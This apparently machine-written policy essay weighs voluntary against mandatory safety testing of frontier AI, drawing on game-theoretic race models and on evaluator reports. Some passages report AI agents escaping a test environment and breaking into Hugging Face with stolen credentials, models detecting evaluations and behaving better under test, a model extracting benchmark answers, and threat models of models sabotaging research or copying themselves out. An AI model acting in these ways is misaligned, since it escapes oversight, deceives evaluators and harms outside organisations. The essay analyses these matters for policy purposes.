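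Even so, the arrangement revealed that Anthropic's public statement about its research speed, though literally true, made the result sound more reassuring than it was. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

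METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and framing.

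Under a yes-or-no score like the one Wang and colleagues used, Anthropic would get the same point for a strong risk report as for a weak one. Someone who reads the private version closely can tell the difference. The most detailed evidence about a developer's conduct therefore comes from Anthropic, which has given outsiders the most access, and the resulting criticism should not be taken as proof that it behaves worse than developers nobody has examined as closely.

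Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on the company. Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026, on the grounds that publishing the redacted material could accelerate other developers. Byrne's reply the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), requested a confidential copy by 11 December.

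Most of the reason Anthropic gave does not apply to his narrower request. A committee can leak, and the company may worry about setting a precedent for other parliaments, but it would have to argue those points separately. If Anthropic agrees to the request, defenders of voluntary arrangements will have a good example of how to protect trade secrets while keeping elected officials informed.

### The OpenAI dismissals

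External evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, which is why three dismissals at OpenAI drew so much attention. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

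On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had done.

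Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

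The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator about a real danger, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely or because the conversation was embarrassing. The written policy, the messages at issue and the findings of OpenAI's investigation would show whether the researchers broke a clear rule. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

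Whatever OpenAI's motives were, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. A researcher who doesn't know which answers might get them fired is safest giving short ones. The evaluator may therefore get all the access in its contract and still never hear about the problem that worries staff most.

A company could reduce that risk by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish good-faith mistakes. Legislators could go further and protect such disclosures by law. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or designated people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

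### What each side can fairly claim

Defenders of voluntary testing can reasonably say that the best-known developers take part. These companies have documented most of the red-teaming they promised, published safety frameworks and given unreleased models to government offices that cannot demand them. Anthropic also let METR publish conclusions that made Anthropic's own report look overconfident.

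It is less clear that the pledges themselves caused any of this. The newest CAISI agreements, for example, followed Mythos and talk of a formal federal review. Companies may cooperate mainly because they fear a law. If so, voluntary testing works best while a law looks likely and could weaken once the threat recedes.

Supporters of mandates can point out that eight of 20 companies missed the deadline in a written promise, even though publishing a document is far easier than delaying a model. Concern for their reputations was plainly not enough to make those eight meet it. But a company that didn't publish may still have tested its models, and the record of voluntary promises can't show that companies would obey a law any better. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach.

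AISI and CAISI could settle much of the dispute about access by publishing a register of major releases. For each model, it would give:

- the date on which the developer offered it for testing, or the fact that it did not;
- the version that testers received, and whether it had reduced guardrails;
- the number of working days they had before release;
- whether they raised a serious concern, and whether the developer changed anything or postponed the release.

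Most of these facts would reveal no trade secrets, and the institutes must already hold nearly all of them. The institutes could delay publishing details of a serious concern until the developer had fixed it. A developer might object to appearing on the register at all, but its objection would also be informative.

The last item matters most. If developers regularly delayed releases or fixed flaws after a bad result, that would be strong evidence that a voluntary regime can hold under commercial pressure. A high participation rate would be very weak evidence of this if developers offered safe models for evaluation early and risky ones late, or released models despite unresolved warnings.

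## Does competition wear down voluntary testing?

A developer that holds back a model to finish testing it may lose customers to one that doesn't wait. Critics of voluntary testing expect this pressure to wear it down, even at companies that want to test. Some leaders of those companies share this worry. Hassabis describes an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress outpaces understanding, and says the field isn't giving itself enough time to deal with the risks.

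### A game with two developers

An invented example shows how this could happen. Two developers compete for a market worth 100. They split it evenly if both test their models or neither does. If only one skips testing, it launches first and takes 75. Testing costs each developer 5. A developer that skips testing causes an expected accident loss of 10 to itself and 10 to its rival, perhaps because an accident scares customers away from the whole industry.

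If both test, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If both skip, each takes 50 but loses 10 to its own accidents and 10 to its rival's, which leaves 30. If only one skips, it earns 75 − 10 = 65, and the developer that tested earns 25 − 5 − 10 = 10.

| What a developer earns | If its rival tests | If its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| By testing | 45 | 10 |
| By skipping | 65 | 30 |

A developer earns 20 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip and earn 30 each, although each would earn 45 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't solve it, because a developer still gains 20 by breaking the promise.

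An expected fine above 20 does solve the problem. The expected fine is the chance of detection times the size of the fine, so a regulator that catches a quarter of the developers that skip testing needs a fine above 80, and one that catches half needs a fine above 40. Courts could have the same effect by making a developer that skips testing pay more than 20 extra in damages. Compensating the rival would account for only 10 of that, so the rest would have to come from claims by outsiders, whose losses the game leaves out.

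The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it applies to only one, that developer tests and its rival doesn't, so the one that tests earns 10 instead of the 30 it would have earned with no law. A developer could therefore sensibly support a mandate for everyone and oppose one that covers only its own country.

Whether existing fines could deter skipping depends on how long the head start lasts. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The developer that skips alone gains 20 on sales of 75, or 27%, so the fine would be too small if those were a year's sales. But a head start may last only a month. If the market of 100 represents one month's sales, 3% of the skipper's annual turnover could reach 27, which would be enough to deter skipping if the regulator caught about three-quarters of skippers.

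Voluntary testing can also last without a law if skipping tests wins a developer fewer extra sales. A developer gains from skipping when the extra sales plus the saved testing cost exceed its own accident loss. In this example, the gain is 25 + 5 and the loss is 10. If the extra sales were below 5, both developers would test. That might happen if tests took days instead of months, or if banks and other large customers refused to buy untested models. Both would also test if the accident loss to a developer that skipped were more than 30. The argument that reputation keeps developers honest depends on one of these conditions being roughly true.

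Repeated competition also helps sustain voluntary testing. Suppose each developer tests until it sees the other skip, then never tests again. A developer that skips gains 20 once but loses 15 in every later round. Testing can then last if the chance of another round is at least 20/35, or about 57%. If a developer finds out only after its rival has skipped twice, the chance has to be at least 76%. Whether testing lasts therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers can see that a rival has skipped.

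### When race models call for regulation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree in a model where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

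When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*μ* per unit cut. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while with five teams it is 80%. If the two teams had half as much enmity, they would choose full safety.

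Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. This result complicates the case for having evaluators publish what models can do.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a race needs regulation at all. In its model, a safe team spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned the most.

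If a large prize is close, unsafe teams collect it *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The teams as a group therefore do better with safety when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a safe team racing an unsafe one loses the prize, so copying leads to safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe teams are 50% faster, these boundaries are 33% and 78%:

- Above 78%, teams choose safety anyway, so regulation has no effect.
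- Between 33% and 78%, teams choose unsafe development although they would all do better with safety. Regulation helps here.
- Below 33%, the teams do better by taking the risk, and forcing them to be safe reduces their welfare.

With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top range disappears, because a single unsafe team can win the race. If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more and safe behaviour spreads on its own. Teams may even become more cautious than is good for them.

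The 33% boundary should not guide policy on frontier AI, because the model includes only the teams' own gains and losses. If each setback also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the team, the lower boundary would fall to about 17%. A catastrophe could hurt outsiders far more than the developer, and the range in which regulation does harm would then almost vanish. The model's finding about over-regulation is more relevant to ordinary products, whose failures mostly hurt the company that sells them.

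### Pledges with a penalty

A regulator usually can't tell how risky an AI race is until the technology is in wide use. Punishing all unsafe development would stop teams from taking worthwhile risks in a low-risk race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed letting pairs of teams agree to be safe and punishing only a team that agrees and then breaks its word. A team that refuses to commit can take risks openly, but it can't exploit the caution of teams willing to commit, because those teams drop their own precautions when they face it.

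This arrangement produced the best outcome for the teams at nearly every level of risk. When risk was low, most teams refused to commit and went fast. At intermediate levels, the most successful strategy was to commit, keep the commitment and punish partners who broke theirs. When risk was high, teams acted safely without any agreement. Results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the other team, did the punishing.

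This is somewhat encouraging for defenders of voluntary testing, but only joining is voluntary in the model, and the penalties for cheating are severe. In the main example, punishment cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the team falls behind those that kept their word. Halving the penalty gave weaker results in the range where safety most needs support. When punishing also hurt the punisher, some teams pledged safety and then cheated.

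The White House accord has no penalty. California's SB 53 is closer to the model because it fines developers that break their own safety frameworks, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't make a leading developer lose its place in the race. The model supports enforcing companies' own promises by law, with much larger penalties.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) proves that, in its model, a low legal minimum for safety can make an AI product less safe than no minimum would. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a specialist field. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is likely, and the two companies work together on one product instead of competing.

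### When companies slow down by themselves

Companies might also slow down out of self-interest. In September 2026, several heads of American developers backed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development to let safety research catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would do this without government involvement.

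Each company in the model continuously chooses a speed between stopping and racing, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, they race. If it is intermediate, they may settle into racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because each company would do better to slow down.

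The risk may have to be very high before companies slow down. In the simplest version of the model, both companies gain from pacing only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra yearly profit growth from racing. If racing adds ten percentage points to annual profit growth, they would accept a risk of nearly 10% a year rather than slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would slow down sooner if they also counted society's losses.

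Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. If competitors learn about a company's internal models only after a delay, it can build a bigger lead before they respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react. Such a team can use information about the race only to judge how much it could gain by cutting corners. Frontier developers release models often and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors can respond is more realistic. Their result favours telling competitors and governments about powerful internal models, which a voluntary regime can do only if every important developer joins.

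### Do people behave like the models?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people playing a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

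The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found, in their fullest analyses, that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled after the opponent had done so.

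The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices, but the association was barely statistically significant in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). These findings were also exploratory, so another experiment should test them. There is stronger evidence that players copied their opponents. If executives behave similarly, one developer's shortcut could spread, and raising the stakes of an accident might do less to stop it than showing developers that their competitors are still testing.

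Most race models also assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this assumption because several AI systems may share a market and companies can cooperate through joint testing or shared benchmarks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have sold competing models side by side for years. A company that can profit from second place has less reason to skip tests. But frontier developers need enormous investment, and investors may care a great deal about who is ahead.

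Competition is only part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies its model to the White House accord, distinguishes the contest between developers from the harm each imposes on others and from their impatience for profits. An agreement that ended the contest would still leave the harm and the impatience.

### From months to days at OpenAI

The clearest report of competition cutting into tests came from the Financial Times in April 2025. OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing but had begun to give testers only days, according to Semafor's summary of the report, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while newer models were sometimes tested for less than a week. One tester called the change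 "reckless".

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. That is better evidence than one disgruntled employee's account, though outsiders can't check how typical the short tests were.

Four days later, OpenAI gave its own reasons for changing how it tests in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. It said it would continue to use expert "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

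This is a reasonable defence for small updates. A company that has spent months testing a model doesn't need to start again after slightly improving its arithmetic, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. But this doesn't refute the claim that testing had become less thorough. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its automated tests alone, so less than a week leaves little time to investigate a worrying result.

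The case is consistent with the game, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the change. OpenAI might have shortened its tests even without competitors, because delay costs a monopolist money too. It would help to know whether testing time fell most before launches that competitors were about to match. Developers could publish the number of working days and expert hours they spent testing each model without revealing many secrets. If those figures held steady when a competitor's launch was imminent, there would be much less reason to worry that competition reduces testing.

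### Promises that depend on competitors

The document OpenAI released that April also allows for weaker safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then make the change only if it:

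- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledged the change publicly;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shared information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI argues that once a dangerous system is freely available, OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less harm. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, refusing the same request mostly inconveniences legitimate users. The third condition also stops OpenAI from undercutting the competitor, so the clause can't start a race to the bottom by itself.

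It could still let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. For example, one careless release might create a 10% risk of a serious attack, and five other developers might then each weaken their safeguards enough to add one percentage point. Each might call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk from 10% to 15%. Whether OpenAI meets the first condition therefore depends on what it compares its change with, and OpenAI chooses the comparison itself.

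In principle, a conditional promise can also discourage bad behaviour. In the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, teams that start safe and then copy their opponent help sustain safety in long races, because an unsafe team soon loses its advantage. But the promise deters a careless developer only if the response would hurt that developer, and a small company that releases an unprotected model may not mind if OpenAI loosens its safeguards afterwards.

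The clause covers safeguards and doesn't mention cutting evaluations. OpenAI would even have to do some extra evaluation to confirm what the competitor's system can do and compare the two companies' protections. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from the new version of its policy. Since 2023, the policy had required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened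 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes competition between developers as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

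This resembles the reasoning in the game, where a developer that tests alone earns 10. But Anthropic claims that a lone pause could also be worse for everyone else. That is true only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and if its research helps enough to justify another powerful model. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

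Anthropic also acted before the problem it described had occurred. The February policy says that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps those words. So the revision shows that Anthropic expected its promise to become too hard to keep and withdrew it in advance, not that a competitor forced it to abandon a pause. Critics of voluntary regimes can reasonably find that more troubling, because a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause.

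The new policy also added commitments to publish a risk report every three to six months, set public safety goals and seek outside review of the reports. Anthropic kept some stronger commitments for cases where it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but credited it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the old promise.

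Competition therefore seems to have weakened the commitment to stop more than the commitment to test. A risk report takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, but a developer that pauses could lose its position in the market. Lawmakers so have a reason to focus on what happens after a bad result, where voluntary promises are weakest. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

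### Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic limited Mythos to its launch partners because of the model's hacking ability, though no American law required this. Anthropic gave up the sales from a general release, and defenders got time to fix bugs before attackers could use the model to find them.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is real evidence against the claim that companies always put speed first. It is weaker evidence about how they act under competitive pressure, because no competitor had a comparable model at the time. Race models predict caution in that position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead leads to more safety. Limited release may also have been good business, since a wave of attacks using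 Mythos would have badly damaged Anthropic's reputation. Holding back a model while a competitor was about to release its equal would be much stronger evidence that voluntary restraint lasts.

The Chinese developer Moonshot had less of a lead to protect it. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Developers compete partly on test scores, and The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

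The sacrifice was modest, however. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one still scored nearly two and a half times as high after the removal. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, after which anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Even without that knowledge, Kimi led all open-weight models on a broad index of abilities a month later, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

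In terms of the two-developer game, Moonshot's precaution lost it few sales, and developers can be expected to take such precautions without a law. The Mythos case shows that a company with a clear lead may accept a larger loss. Neither case involved a developer that found a serious danger just before launch, when a competitor was close behind and most of the developer's customers could switch.

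## Are the tests good enough to write into law?

If a law forbids the release of any model that fails a test, and the test is a poor guide to danger, the law will keep harmless models off the market and give dangerous ones official clearance. Most of the evidence for this objection comes from evaluators and developers themselves. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos system card, notes that since February 2026 Anthropic's own policy has put less weight on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall judgement of risk.

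### What a failed attempt proves

A model that fails to break into a test network has failed only with the tools, prompts and computing power that evaluators gave it.

Evaluators usually limit computing power by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and a security firm, Irregular, raised their caps. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same amount to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

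If a law barred any model that succeeded more than 20% of the time, the result could depend on how many tokens the evaluator let the model use. On AISI's illustrative figures, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, so the model would exceed 20% at around 14 million tokens. Unless the law also set the budget, one evaluator could follow it and clear the model after stopping at 10 million tokens, while another could follow it and block the same model after continuing to 20 million.

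AISI's headline measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours to 14 when AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI had used the lower cap to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledged that it "understates what frontier models can do".

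More computing power doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed in one benchmark, yet a much larger token budget barely improved its success rate. AISI also found that models stopped improving within the standard budget on a set of medical questions. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running its code. So a regulator can't correct a test run with little computing power by adding a fixed margin to the score.

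Testing is fairly cheap for tasks of moderate length. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost around $9,500. Longer tasks would cost much more, because AISI estimates that work which takes an expert a week needs billions of tokens. Its most expensive runs cost just under $60, and at that rate a billion tokens could cost up to $1,200, which would bring the same 950 attempts to over $1 million. That's still little for a frontier developer, but a lot for a public laboratory that tests many models. AISI warned in a July briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

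A correct result can also go out of date. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules aimed at the model alone become less effective as more progress comes from "non-model gains", such as extra computing power while the model runs or improvements to the system around it after training. A model that correctly passed in March could exceed the limit in September because somebody wrote better software for it. A single test at release would miss this, whether voluntary or mandatory, but a legal certificate makes the problem worse because customers may go on trusting it.

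### Tests that models have outgrown

Evaluators also run out of hard tasks. AISI has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% of the expert-level ones, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported in 2026. A later version of Mythos then completed all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

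METR (2026) had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

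A test that models have solved still shows that they can do everything in it, and if those tasks are dangerous enough, that may be all a regulator needs to know. The result is harder to interpret when the tasks are only a stand-in for the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on testing that the company published with the model, gives an example. A version without safeguards scored within the company's range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared to be too easy and the targets were simulated people.

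The card's findings on biological and chemical weapons would be harder to turn into a pass mark. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level of notable ability. Even so, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It assumes that Mythos 5.1 can and applies the matching safeguards.

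That is sensible, and a law could copy it. Once a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous, evaluators have to find out whether its safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them, but no longer have to settle exactly how capable the model is. A pass mark for safeguards has problems too, since testers may again fail to break them only because they didn't try hard enough.

### Models that recognise a test

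Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or takes unauthorised actions. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in real use.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by reading a model's internal states with interpretability tools. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a score of 6 or more means that this belief shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) collected the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Claude Opus 5 scored 6 or more in 32% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.1 in 35%, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Mythos 5.2 in 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader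 can't tell whether 43% should cause alarm.

The problem extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Evidence on the effect is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a test of behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, tests will make the newest models look safer than they are.

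OpenAI found the opposite when it compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. This suggests that models often fail because they guess wrongly what the evaluator wants, and that a strict pass mark would block some models that behave acceptably with customers.

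Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see what changes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this caused "modest increases" in some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. One innocent explanation Anthropic offered is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, and so would protect real users too.

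Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model's awareness that it is being tested, because the model would have to fail on purpose to hide what it can do. Anthropic looked for deliberate failure in 800 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5.1 on biology and hacking and generally saw no sign of it, though the grader could only catch cases that left some trace in the text. Awareness can also raise an ability score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which benchmark it was facing and obtained the answers. AISI staff read transcripts to check for cheating before the institute publishes results, and to its knowledge no model has cheated without getting caught. However, pre-deployment testing leaves little time for reading transcripts.

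### One model, two scores

A legal standard should give the same answer whoever applies it. Anthropic's system card contains a small example of how easily that fails. The company updated the software for a multiple-choice virology test, and two of its models changed places:

| Model | Older version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

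A statute with a limit of 0.57 would have blocked Opus 5 and cleared Mythos 5 under the older version, and done the reverse under the updated one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but under that statute they would determine which model was blocked.

Human judges disagree much more. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four. A regulator who used the highest rating would reach a very different conclusion from one who used the average, and with so few experts, the result could depend on who was chosen.

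Two measures of the same thing can also give opposite results. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than recent models on one measure and less often on another, and that Anthropic seemed confident the second was wrong. AISI has also revised its estimates quickly. In November 2025 it thought the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's July study found that the choice of token budget alone could change the estimated rate of progress by about 60%.

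Disagreement between evaluators is unsurprising in a young science. Published budgets, shared software and larger panels would reduce it, and AISI has asked evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, time and cost. Until they do, a developer that fails one evaluator's test can fairly argue that another evaluator would have passed it.

### Dangers that come before release

Even a perfect test at release would come too late for some risks. In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR gave three ways this could happen:

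- Thieves or foreign governments could steal the model and use it, whether or not the developer ever planned to sell it.
- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers, possibly while still in training.

METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers and developers must secure long before anyone deploys them. It considered testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. It also wanted companies to forecast what a model would be able to do, test it before their own staff use it widely, protect it from theft, monitor how it behaves internally and tell the public how they make these decisions.

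The argument looked fairly speculative when METR made it, but much less so after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

Executive Order 14409 times early access to a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the 30 days began. Defenders of voluntary testing therefore can't rely on the order or CAISI's agreements, as they stand, to address internal use. Some companies do more. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring of staff use, but competitors don't have to do any of this. The report also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

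METR's argument gives supporters of mandates a reason to be careful about when a model must pass the tests. A duty to pass before release doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps to itself, and it could make matters worse. A company whose model fails may go on using it to write code and train its successor, and outsiders would then know less about the model than if customers had it. The duty could instead start when a model enters widespread internal use, as METR's advice implies.

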